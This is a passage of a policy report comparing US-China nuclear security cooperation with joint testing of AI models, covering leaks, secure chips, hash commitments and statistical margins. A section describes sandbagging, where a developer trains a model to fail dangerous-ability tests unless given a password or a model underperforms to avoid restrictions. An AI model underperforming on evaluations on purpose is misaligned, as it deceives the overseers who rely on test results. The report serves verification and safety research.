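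The Americans also taught little in Beijing that they withheld from other countries. According to VOA's *Nuclear Security Cooperation with China*, an American government editorial, the United States was working with existing or planned centers in Japan, South Korea and Kazakhstan. The United States had held more than 50 training sessions and technical exchanges with China before the Beijing center opened.

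Some American know-how moved to Beijing, including the layout of Sandia's test areas. The center's analytical laboratory has a clean room for finding tiny traces of nuclear material. Inspectors use such traces to detect undeclared nuclear work, so a country that can find them also has a better idea of what its own secret work might leave behind. But the center held far less worth stealing than a weapons laboratory does.

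### What the center left out

The same design meant Americans learned little about the Chinese sites they wanted to make safer. The agreement covered training, measurement, detection and emergency response, and gave neither country a right to inspect the other's sites. An American could teach a Chinese security manager for two weeks and never find out whether anything changed at the manager's plant.

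The military sector's absence mattered because defense laboratories and facilities controlled most of China's weapons-usable material and all of its warheads. Zhang wrote in 2016 that the two governments had not even discussed working directly on security at these sites since 1999.

American critics, by contrast, worried that China would use the American equipment and training at sites involved in making nuclear weapons, as they told The Washington Times when construction began in 2013. The newspaper also objected that China had never helped the United States resolve past nuclear espionage, and asked why taxpayers should pay for security in the world's second-largest economy. John Tkacik, a former State Department intelligence official, thought the center might be worthwhile if it provided insight into China's nuclear material and its control over its weapons. Otherwise, he said, the Chinese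 knew their own limitations and could afford to fix them.

A White House spokeswoman replied that the center would not be involved in securing Chinese weapons. This answered the charge that the center would help China's arsenal, but it also confirmed the gap that troubled Zhang. A stronger reply was the argument that had justified the work in Russia, that Americans are safer when a rival's bomb material is locked up. Nick Winowich, a Sandia engineer, came close to making this argument at the opening when he said, "It's in our national interest that everybody's nuclear materials are secure."

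The complaint about espionage was weak because the center exposed so little. Tkacik's objection was better, because China could clearly afford the work and the center's designers had kept weapons out of it, which made it a poor way to learn about Chinese weapons. American money could still buy influence over how China trained its guards and regular contact with the officials in charge.

### Did Chinese sites become more secure?

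The most concrete results of the wider cooperation did not depend on the center. Two research reactors stopped using highly enriched uranium, which is easier to confirm than better guarding. In 2015, with American cooperation, China finished converting a reactor to fuel that cannot be used in a bomb. In April 2019, the head of the NNSA told Congress that the agency had worked with China, Nigeria and the International Atomic Energy Agency to convert a Nigerian reactor. The old fuel went back to China, which left Nigeria with no highly enriched uranium.

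The best outside view of security at Chinese sites dates from around 2014, before the center opened. Zhang, in *Continuing and Expanding US-China Cooperation on Nuclear Security*, found that China had made significant progress since 2001 and gave American cooperation much of the credit. His list of next steps shows how much remained to be done:

- **Rules.** China still needed to update and enforce its regulations, draft an atomic energy law and make its regulators more independent. About ten years later, according to NTI, American and Chinese experts were still exchanging updates on the law.
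- **Exercises.** He wanted China to adopt realistic tests, including "force-on-force" exercises in which a team of mock attackers takes on a site's guards. He suggested inviting Chinese experts to watch them at American sites.
- **Theft by employees.** The greatest concern was at plants that process nuclear material in bulk, where small losses are hard to notice, and at stores of material suitable for weapons.
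- **Security culture.** Each important site needed a program to find out whether its staff took security seriously, and to improve matters if they did not.

The center could help with the exercises and with training against theft. It could do less for the independence of regulators, and may even have complicated it. SNSTC reports in *SNSTCs Practice in Training and Human Capacity Building* that it inspects sites, supports the licensing of nuclear material, works on regulations and trains the people it inspects. Combining these jobs concentrates expertise, but inspectors who find badly trained guards may be criticizing training that their own colleagues gave.

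Trainee numbers show that China made an effort, but not whether its guards respond to alarms. In Russia, American auditors visited sites, set off the metal detectors, and found that guards ignored them. The center gave the auditors no way to do this in China. Zhang proposed that China let international teams evaluate its security periodically and that it publish more about its security without revealing sensitive details, either of which would provide better evidence than attendance.

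### Did the methods reach military sites?

Hecker gives two answers to this question in his memoir. He first writes that "we are not sure how much" of the improvements China's defense complex adopted, because the Americans had lost direct contact with it. A few pages later, he says that three decades of cooperation "greatly enhanced" security at all Chinese nuclear sites.

The methods could plausibly have spread from civilian to military facilities in several ways. The China Atomic Energy Authority is responsible for controlling both civilian and military nuclear material, so its officials could apply lessons from one to the other. Zhang reports that people from defense facilities attended some of the civilian activities. Hecker says the weapons academy also benefited from working with the China Institute of Atomic Energy, the main civilian partner. Pregenzer noted in 2011 that the planned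 center's facilities would be "broadly applicable to military applications," since the principles of guarding nuclear material are much the same in both sectors.

Hecker kept some contact with the weapons side through Stanford University, which he joined in 2005. From 2014 he and colleagues ran workshops in Beijing on nuclear terrorism. Most of the Chinese analysts came from the institute that does the weapons academy's theoretical work on warhead design. The academy's experts were evidently interested in the subject, but they studied how to analyze threats and did not guard warheads or count plutonium.

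Zhang also thought it reasonable to expect good practices to spread, but he expected the benefit to be limited while outsiders did not know the military sites' problems. His view is better supported. Some of the methods probably did reach military sites, since Chinese officials had the means and a good reason to pass them on, but nobody outside China has published evidence that security improved greatly at every one of them. Like Hecker, the American critics of 2013 assumed that the lessons would spread, and they had no more evidence for it than he does.

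### How official participation lapsed

Official contact was at its height when the center opened. Presidents Xi and Obama had agreed in 2015 to hold an annual nuclear security dialogue, and officials met in Stockholm in February 2016 and in Washington in May 2017. The third meeting, in Beijing on April 17, 2018, appears to have been the last. *The Third China-United States Nuclear Security Dialogue* (2018), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that the two sides praised their joint projects and agreed to make full use of the center.

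The same year, the Trump administration heavily restricted exports of civilian nuclear technology to China, as Yanliang Pan recounts in the history for AFSA. Officials cited theft of technology, including the hacking of the reactor company Westinghouse, and feared that China would use American designs to power naval vessels. The restrictions applied to reactor technology and did not forbid training guards, but the concerns behind them made any nuclear work with China harder to defend in Washington.

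Arms control officials from both countries still discussed nuclear security, among many other subjects, when they met in Washington in November 2023, according to a Chinese government statement reported by CGTN (2023). Official engagement had stopped by 2026, but neither country seems to have announced an end to it the way Russia did in 2014.

Money was not the main obstacle either. After 2014 Congress largely cut off nuclear security funds for Russia, but it treated China more leniently. A December 2016 law, listed in the U.S. Code as *Limitation on availability of funds for Cooperative Threat Reduction activities*, allows the Pentagon to commit threat-reduction money for work in China only in six-month installments. Before each installment, the Pentagon must report to Congress on China's record, including whether China has acted against Li Fangwei, whom American prosecutors charged in 2014,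 and whether it has supplied missile parts to other countries. A bad report does not automatically stop the money. The provision was still in the U.S. Code in April 2026.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, the center's main American partner, had even more freedom. *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* (Nikitin, 2024) mentions no ban on spending the agency's nonproliferation money in China.

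Visits in the other direction have become harder. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported on a provision that was to bar citizens of China and three other countries from the three American weapons laboratories starting in April 2025. The energy secretary could make exceptions, and the ban did not cover people involved in certain nonproliferation work. The ban would complicate a revival of the annual dialogue, but it cannot explain the lapse, because the last dialogue took place years earlier. The political rivalry that NTI blames is the more likely cause.

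In Russia, some American-funded equipment fell into disrepair when the Americans lost access. The Chinese center had its own staff and budget from the start, and it had trained thousands of people by 2020, so losing its American partner did not threaten its existence.

### The July 2026 meeting

American experts returned to the center in July 2026 for a Track II dialogue that had met several times since 2018. SNSTC hosted this round with NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, so a Chinese government body took part directly. The participants on both sides still came from research centers and technical institutes.

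Simon Thorpe, a fellow at NTI, reports that the experts agreed on more than official relations would suggest. They thought AI could help operators test more realistic attacks and track nuclear material, especially in transit. They also worried about AI-driven cyberattacks, machine errors and staff who rely too much on a model. They agreed that humans must stay involved in every AI-assisted decision at nuclear facilities, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency should have the money and authority to govern such uses. Both delegations also insisted that nuclear facilities should be off limits to military strikes.

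Experts can take these positions without giving anything up, and the positions bind neither government. But the meeting restored contact between specialists at the center their governments had built for such contact, and NTI says they identified opportunities for official cooperation. Neither NTI nor Thorpe reports any promise of new equipment, joint courses or another official dialogue.

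## What could a joint AI test expose, and would the nuclear protections work?

The United States and China could safely share the training center near Beijing because its mock facility used invented numbers. A joint AI test would be harder to run without exposing secrets, because neither country would learn anything about the real models by testing a made-up one. Some of the nuclear protections could still keep a model's weights and the test questions fairly safe if both countries trust whoever controls the computers. If a rival controls them, today's chips do not offer enough protection. The nuclear record also doesn't show how to tell whether a developer limited its model's performance during a test.

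### What could leak

What a tester can learn depends first on access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes three levels. With black-box access, testers send questions and see only the answers. Grey-box access adds partial information about the model's inner workings and may let testers train it further. White-box access includes the weights. More access allows a more thorough test but makes theft easier. Hurel and colleagues considered only independent testers, not governments, and some of their safeguards are contracts, which would be hard to enforce against a rival state.

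Losing the weights would do the most damage. A thief can train away the stolen model's safeguards, and the owner cannot get the copy back. Most tests do not require access to the weights, so the main risks of theft come from white-box access, a stolen password or a flaw in the computers running the test. A rival could also train its own model to imitate the answers it receives. A few hundred short answers would not help much, but many thousands of detailed ones might.

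Elicitation methods leak more easily, because whoever runs the model can normally read every prompt. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step." This improved performance on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their models. A leaked method helps a rival until the rival would have found it independently. That may not take long, but RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up.

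Test questions about biological weapons or hacking can themselves contain dangerous knowledge. A good question shows which step specialists find difficult, and the marking key gives the solution. RAND's commentary adds that a developer could use a hacking test to train the ability it measures. The model attempts a task, a program marks the attempt, and training reinforces whatever worked. A leak could be serious and permanent. A stolen warhead design is of little use without a state's factories and plutonium, but a small group might be able to use some of the knowledge in a biology test.

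Test results are sensitive too. A rival can learn from a high hacking score what kind of attack to prepare for, and may learn from a low one that it is ahead. Sharing a public model's score reveals little, because the rival can already query the model, but an unreleased model's score may be one of the developer's most valuable secrets. The countries would be running the test to share some of this information, so they would have to decide how much to reveal.

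Working together also exposes people and computer systems. An intelligence service can learn who knows what and approach them later. Test software can contain hidden code, and a login that still works after the test gives a rival a way back in. Bucknall and colleagues think a partner probably could not misuse access to a model unnoticed. They may be right, but detecting the misuse afterward would not help if the partner had already reached the weights.

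### Which kinds of cooperation are safest?

Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. The work could advance the most capable AI worldwide, help the rival catch up, expose other sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm. They rate four kinds of work on each risk:

| Kind of work | Advances AI worldwide | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives a chance to do harm |
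|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols do best because they consist of what both sides already know. Verification research develops ways to check claims about, for example, how much computing power a developer used to train a model. The partners can limit this research to claims that reveal nothing new about either side's models. The main danger is that one partner hides a flaw in a jointly built tool and later uses that flaw to fake compliance. Publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws would reduce that danger.

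Evaluations are less suitable for cooperation between rivals because good testing relies on elicitation (drawing out a model's full abilities) and, for some subjects, on specialist knowledge of weapons or hacking. Bucknall and colleagues still suggest that rivals test together, starting with less sensitive subjects such as a model's tendency to give false or biased answers.

The ratings are preliminary judgments of risk and don't weigh benefits. Evaluations get a single rating of "moderate", which is probably too low for a biological weapons test and too high for a test of biased answers. The good ratings for verification apply to research on methods, which two countries can do with public models. Using those methods to check a rival would eventually require the rival to load a secret model into the verification machine.

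RAND's commentary likewise considers nontechnical subjects, such as how to report AI accidents, safer to discuss. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, is more open to discussing technical methods. He thinks sharing ways to test for dangerous abilities could be one of the most valuable results of talks with China, though he admits that testing for an ability can be close to building it. If a technique made models 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to adopt it. But nobody can measure either effect that precisely, and the methods that best reveal a dangerous ability often also help a developer improve it.

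### Nuclear protections and their AI equivalents

| Nuclear protection | Closest AI arrangement | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built test object: in 1988 each country chose a device that revealed little | A small, old or public model | The results say little about the most capable models |
| Approved instruments: recorders too slow to capture weapon secrets | Test software that both sides inspect and then lock | Software can hide flaws, and a fixed test may miss abilities that better prompting would bring out |
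| Limited output: the two sides exchanged only agreed data | A total score, or pass or fail | Repeated tests can reveal individual answers |
| Information barrier: a machine measured plutonium and showed only colored lights | A secure chip that runs the test and releases only the result | Whoever has the chip may be able to break into it |
| Civilian counterparts: civilian agencies ran the Beijing center | Civilian testing institutes | The NSA runs classified tests in the United States, and a civilian institute may never see a military model |

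Testing a harmless object would reveal less in AI than it did in 1988. CORRTEX relied on the physics of a shock wave in rock, which is much the same for any ordinary bomb of a given yield, so a trial on one device was useful for measuring others. A trial on a small AI model can show that the software works and the secrets stay hidden, but not that the same prompts would draw out a larger model's full capabilities.

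Limiting the output also works only if both sides fix the questions in advance. Otherwise, a rival could ask for the total score on 200 questions and then for the total on 199 of them. If the model gave the same answers both times, the difference would show whether it got the omitted question right. As with plutonium measurements, the host has to limit how often the rival can measure and what it can change between measurements.

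### Are the technical tools ready?

Remote access, in which the model stays on its developer's computers, is ready now. It protects the model's weights but exposes the test questions, which the developer could keep and use for training. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect neither side well enough and protect testers least.

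Secure computing is meant to protect both sides' secrets. Its chips keep data encrypted in memory, so the computer's operator cannot read it there. They also sign a record of the software they have loaded, which each side can check before sending its secrets. The developer then sends the encrypted weights, the tester sends the encrypted questions, and only the agreed result comes out.

Progress on this has been quick. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a 2024 trial that the nonprofit ran with Anthropic and Britain's testing institute, but the model and the biology questions were already public. On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial with real secrets. Singapore's AI safety institute and AVERI, an American auditing group, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, with unpublished questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used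 for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or the model's responses. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) reports that the American testing center agreed in March 2026 to study such methods with OpenMined, including for cases where national security requires secrecy.

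Speed and size are no longer the main obstacles. In June 2025, Nvidia's secure mode worked on only one H100 chip at a time, too little for a frontier model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) still described this limit. Two months later, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reported tests of a model with 229 billion weights on newer chips in secure mode. The model ran about 1.5% slower than normal on four chips and 3% slower on eight, though poor settings could raise the slowdown to 30–40%. Asad and Grunseid work for a vendor and measured only speed, not whether the protection holds.

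Security against a rival is the weak point. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue announced that they had recovered secrets from encrypted data by attaching a device to the connection between a server's processor and its memory. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms the attack and says the company plans no fix, because its product was never meant to stop physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on physical attacks. The affected Intel processors include the Xeon 6 family, which Asad and Grunseid used. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) says Nvidia's secure mode is not designed to withstand advanced physical attacks either. It warns that an attacker might extract the keys a chip uses to sign its records. With those keys, a host could forge the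 proof that the right test had run.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that manufacturers accepted this weakness in return for speed, so customers have to trust the company that guards the machines. The August trial used machines in Google's own cloud, and Singapore could reasonably trust Google not to attack its own chips to steal test questions. An American or Chinese intelligence service would have much more to gain from such an attack, and the means to carry it out.

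The two countries could put the machines in a place they both guard. They would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) suggests running the same test on chips from several manufacturers, so that each side can rely on the result from the chip whose manufacturer it trusts. But this puts the secrets on every chip, so a thief needs to break only one.

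Cryptographic commitments are simpler and ready to use. A computer turns a file into a short string of digits called a hash. Changing a single weight in a model changes its hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the weights. A country can publish the hash of its model before a test and show later that it did not switch files. Commitments to scores need more care because a 200-question test has only 201 possible totals, so a rival could compute the hash of each one and see which matches. Attaching a long random number to the score before hashing it prevents this.

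A commitment shows that something has not changed, but it doesn't show that it was right in the first place. Zero-knowledge proofs could also show, without revealing the model, that a particular model produced an answer, but Schnabl and colleagues judge them to be orders of magnitude slower than secure chips.

### Is the tested model the deployed one?

Schnabl and colleagues designed a way to connect a test result to the model that people use:

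1. The developer loads the model into a secure machine, and the tester loads the questions and the test software.
2. The machine computes a hash of each and runs the test.
3. It publishes a signed record that ties these hashes to the score.
4. When someone later uses the model on another secure machine, that machine compares the model's hash with the record and refuses to run a different one.

They tried this with a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1. It produced only 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip. It was slow mostly because they chose a secure machine without a graphics chip, so the result is weak evidence of what newer hardware can do.

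An exact match is a strict requirement because developers often change a model between the outside test and the release. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping a secure log of every change, so that a tester could see that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one. But even small changes can affect performance. Schnabl and colleagues had to compress their model to fit it into the secure machine, and its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 58.9% to 51.4%.

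If the model is available to the public, testers can do a simpler check by putting the same questions to the public version and seeing whether it performs about as well as the one they tested.

Neither method reveals a model that the developer keeps to itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that checks on public models miss secret uses such as cyberattacks. Spies or unusual economic growth might reveal a powerful hidden model, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that two of the most worrying uses, hacking and AI research, may be hard to detect. A model running in a data center sends out no signal like the seismic waves that a large nuclear explosion sends around the world.

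### Could a model underperform on purpose?

A developer that wants a rival to underestimate its model can make the model fail the test. For example, it could train the model to answer biology questions incorrectly unless the prompt contains a password. Secure chips and hashes would not detect this, because they would confirm only that the correct model had answered the correct questions and received a low score.

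Cheating this way also takes far fewer resources than digging a cavity to muffle a nuclear explosion, since an AI developer might need only some extra training or an instruction to the model. A model might also underperform without its developer's knowledge, for instance if it had learned that doing well on dangerous tasks leads to restrictions.

Testers can look for hidden abilities by training the model a little on similar tasks or examining its inner workings. Both methods require at least grey-box access and reveal the tester's methods to the developer. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, it may be impossible to prove that a test has revealed everything a sufficiently advanced model can do.

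Testers can also compare a model's test score with its performance elsewhere. A model that writes excellent software for paying customers but fails easy hacking tasks would deserve suspicion. The comparison works less well for biology, where few customers ask for anything close to the dangerous tasks.

A high score is therefore better evidence than a low one, because the developer cannot easily fake an ability the model lacks if the questions are new and the right model is answering them. A joint test could convince a rival that a model is dangerous, but it would be much weaker evidence that a model is safe.

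### How AI differs from a bomb test

A nuclear test's yield is a single physical quantity with an agreed limit, while AI ability has no agreed unit. A score of 60% depends on which questions the testers chose, and a model that scores 60% is not twice as dangerous as one that scores 30%. Even with a perfectly accurate score, two governments could not determine whether a model had broken a rule until they agreed on what score is too high.

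An agreement is also harder to reach because AI models are replaced quickly and belong to private companies. A warhead design can stay in service for decades, but a developer may replace its model within weeks, so a test that takes months to negotiate may cover a model nobody uses anymore. The US government owned the bomb it exploded in 1988 and could decide who measured the explosion, whereas the companies that own American frontier models may not want a Chinese institute involved.

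Other differences make AI testing easier. The 1988 experiment required planes full of equipment and weeks of drilling at secret sites. An AI test can run over the internet, so no foreigner needs to enter a laboratory or meet its staff. Testers can also run the same model thousands of times and try again if they make a mistake, which they can't do with a bomb that has exploded. They can test a rival's public models without permission, and the American testing center's job already includes evaluating such models.

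### An example with 200 questions

Suppose two countries agree on 200 questions. Each runs them on its own model and sends the other only the total score. Country A's model gets 120 right, or 60%, and Country B's gets 104, or 52%.

Each score is uncertain, because another 200 questions of the same kind would have given a somewhat different result. If the questions are a random sample and each answer is independent of the others, the 95% margin is

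margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. For A, this is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 7 percentage points. The margin for the difference between two such scores is larger by a factor of √2, or about 10 points. The 8-point gap between A and B could therefore be chance.

The countries could narrow the margin of error by sharing the result for each question. Suppose they find that both models answered the same 92 questions correctly and the same 68 incorrectly, while only A got another 28 right and only B got another 12 right. Because the models differ on only 40 questions, the margin for the difference between their scores shrinks to about 6 points, so the 8-point gap is probably real. But each country would also learn which questions the other's model can answer. Adding questions would reveal less, though at these scores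 the countries would need about 740 questions to reach a 5-point margin if they shared only total scores.

Exchanging only total scores hides the weights, the prompts and the individual answers. It also hides things the other country needs to know, such as which model was tested and whether anyone actually ran the test. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that scores reported by the developer give very little confidence on their own. Because both countries can read all 200 questions, neither can include dangerous knowledge that the other lacks without revealing it.

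Knowing the questions in advance also lets a country train its model on them. To limit this, the countries could write 2,000 questions, publish the hashes of their models, and only then draw 200 at random. A country could still train on all 2,000, but it would get less from memorizing answers. The hashes would reveal any change to the model after the draw.

Differences in elicitation can be larger than these margins. On the general-knowledge test, the full Llama model scored 58.9% when Schnabl and colleagues gave it the questions without examples. Meta had published a score of 66.7%, using prompts with five worked examples. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap of nearly 8 points to prompting. The gap exceeds the 7-point margin for a single score, but some of it may be chance because they asked only 500 questions. The compressed version, also tested without examples, scored 15 points below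 Meta's figure, which exceeds the 10-point margin for a difference. Two countries that started with the same model could therefore conclude that one was far ahead if they compressed and prompted it differently.

Asking more questions would not solve this. With 2,000 questions, the margin of error for the difference falls to about 3 points, but an 8-point gap caused by prompting stays at 8. The gap is a systematic error, like the one that led analysts using the Nevada formula to overestimate the size of Soviet explosions.

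The countries could calibrate their methods, as seismologists calibrate a test site, by first testing the same public model. If A gets 66% from it and B gets 58%, their methods probably differ by about 8 points, and they can correct for that when comparing their own models. But the correction is also uncertain, and with 200 questions in each test, it widens the final comparison's margin of error to about 14 points. The correction also works only if a prompting method helps every model equally, which it may not.

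## Which kinds of AI testing with China do the nuclear cases support?

The nuclear cases best support exchanging AI testing methods with China and jointly testing models whose weights anyone can download. They give weaker support to parallel testing and to a shared center. They count against giving a rival access to an unreleased model, at least until the two countries agree on a limit to verify. In public, American officials have proposed only an exchange of methods.

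### Official talks in late 2026

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They then went more than two years without another round, which Xiao (2026) finds remarkable in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel ended with the change of US president, mainly because generalist diplomats and National Security Council staff ran it. Neither country had given the job to an institution with technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over them, and neither has done so since.

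Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start again. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, and their teams discussed AI during trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive." *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two sides agreed to keep talking and proposed a system for warning each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

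Days later, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The two governments nevertheless announced a continuing dialogue and an incident channel on September 25 and 26. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. The White House said the leaders had agreed on its term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The difference could matter, because the attempt to revive the laboratory exchanges after 2004 failed over the wording of a letter.

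Bessent went further on November 10, saying he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release," according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that, a week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

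At their November 19 meeting in Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The main result on AI was an agreement that no major military operation should start without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's account of the meeting, which also covered chips and trade but did not return to testing. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips. The same day, China's foreign ministry objected to "closed and exclusive" circles after the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami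 in mid-December.

### Experts and testers outside the official talks

There are many more unofficial contacts. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, counts 12 Track II dialogues between China and the West. One such dialogue held its 13th round in Dubai in November 2025 with more than 30 people, according to Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (2025). Participants worked on sorting AI risks into tiers and on what each country means by "loss of control." In August 2026, Chinese officials also attended a dialogue in Beijing that included both government and private participants and had AI on its agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

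Chinese testing has grown as well. China requires developers to register many models and have them tested. Its early rules mostly controlled information online, but Sheehan writes that regulators have since added strict rules for companion chatbots and are starting to cover AI agents. Concordia AI runs its own platform for monitoring frontier risks. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reports that in early 2026 safeguards against misuse were improving, but safety against loss of control had stagnated. Because Concordia publishes its findings, Americans can compare them with their own without asking Beijing for anything.

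The international network of testing institutes, which China has not joined, held its first joint testing exercise in 2024. American, British and Singaporean testers examined Llama 3.1, a Meta model with public weights.

### Five arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Closest nuclear case | What each side would learn | What could leak | Likeliest cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging test methods | 1998 demonstration of security equipment in Beijing | How the other looks for dangerous abilities | Elicitation methods, dangerous knowledge in test questions | One side offers little, or a scandal stops the meetings |
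| Parallel testing | 1988 exchange of yields from past explosions | A score for the other's model | How capable an unreleased model is | Nobody can tell whether the score is honest |
| Joint tests of a public model | Measurements of unclassified plutonium at Sarov | Whether two teams get the same result | Elicitation methods, ways around safeguards | A bad result embarrasses one country's developer |
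| Shared center | Center of Excellence near Beijing | How the other's specialists work | Names of people to recruit, access to computers | The center trains people but never tests an important model |
| Access to an unreleased model | Soviet and Russian measurements in Nevada, 1991–92 | What the rival's best model can do | Weights, test questions, the score itself | No agreed limit, or a model that underperforms on purpose |

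### Exchanging test methods

At the 1998 demonstration, each side saw the other's equipment working without visiting a secret site. AI testers could similarly show each other how they write test questions, check for errors and decide whether a result is reliable.

Americans could learn from China about incident reporting. RAND noted in January 2025 that all three Chinese regulations on AI required some form of it, while the United States was still debating it. RAND also suggested discussing how to set "red lines," the levels of ability at which a model needs closer attention.

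Sheehan thinks such talks are useful even without trust. If Chinese officials say they take a risk seriously, Americans can ask a few detailed questions to find out whether they have thought about it. The Russian case supports him. In 1992 Hecker learned a great deal when his Russian hosts could not say how they would notice missing plutonium. Talks reveal much less about intentions. At Mianyang in 1994, the Chinese hosts talked about safety but did not mention that week's warhead test.

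### Parallel testing

Parallel testing is closer to the data exchange of June 1988 than to the 1988 experiment. In the experiment, each country supplied its own test object, as it would in parallel testing, but visitors from the other country measured the explosion with their own cable in the ground. In the June exchange, each country gave the other the yields of five past tests, and neither could check the other's figures. Those figures became more useful once visitors had measured an explosion themselves.

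A reported score has the same weakness, and a developer that wants to look harmless can make its model score low. Parallel testing would still be a good rehearsal, because it would force both countries to agree on questions, scoring and elicitation, and to find out where they use the same words differently. The risk tiers that experts discussed in Dubai could eventually supply the missing threshold. Until then, neither government should be reassured by a low score from the other.

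Sheehan's proposal, "AI safety in parallel," has a similar name but is looser. He wants each country to make its own models safer for its own reasons and to tell the other broadly what it is doing, without a shared procedure or an exchange of scores.

### Joint tests of a public model

Inspectors could check Sarov's plutonium-measuring system on unclassified material before relying on it for secret objects. Public models can do the same job for AI testers. Chinese companies publish the weights of many strong models, partly to make up for their weaker chips, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*. A joint test could therefore use one Chinese model and one American one:

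1. The two teams choose the models and publish a hash of each file, so that both can confirm they are testing the same thing.
2. They agree on questions that contain no dangerous knowledge, for example whether a model invents facts or obeys instructions hidden in a document.
3. Each team tests both models on its own computers, with its own elicitation.
4. They exchange every answer and compare them one by one.
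5. They run the test again with identical elicitation, to see how much of the difference came from the prompts.

Comparing individual answers is safe here because both sides can already question the model as often as they like. It also takes fewer questions. If two teams disagree on 20% of the answers, as the two models did in the 200-question example, they need about 300 questions for a margin of error of 5 percentage points, rather than the roughly 740 they would need if they compared only total scores.

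Step 5 reveals the most, because the teams have to show each other their prompts. They should use ordinary prompts there and keep their best ones secret. They also need to decide beforehand what to do if they find something dangerous, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A sensible rule would be to tell the developer privately before publishing anything, which would also reduce the risk of publicly humiliating either country's industry.

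These results would provide little information about the strongest secret models. The exercise is meant to show whether American and Chinese testers can agree about a model when neither side has a reason to cheat. If they can't, they would have no hope of resolving a dispute about a secret model.

### A shared center

China had built the Center of Excellence, staffed it and paid to run it, so the center kept operating after official American participation lapsed. A center in a third country would give both sides more confidence in the computers, since neither would control the building, but it might have no owner with as strong a reason to keep it open.

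Singapore would be a plausible host. Its institute has already tested a Google model with secret questions, and it works with American testers. China might object that Singapore belongs to a network China has not joined. China's foreign ministry also said in September that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, according to the state news agency Xinhua.

Whoever hosts it, the center would probably resemble the one near Beijing. It would offer good courses and use public or specially made models, but it would not reveal what either country is really building. It would be useful for training testers, but politicians should not present it as a way to check on a rival.

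### Access to an unreleased model

The Soviet and Russian teams that measured American explosions in 1991 and 1992 had years of preparation, an agreed limit and approved instruments.

No AI test yet has an agreed limit comparable to the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, and secure chips do not protect a model or a set of questions from a government that physically controls the chips. The Americans would also need a developer's consent. Even a tester who did everything right might see only what the model or its developer revealed. This kind of joint testing could become reasonable if the two countries adopted a limit and found a way to guard the machines together, but in Shenzhen Trump rejected global rules, so an agreed limit is unlikely soon.

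### What nuclear locks show about sharing safety methods

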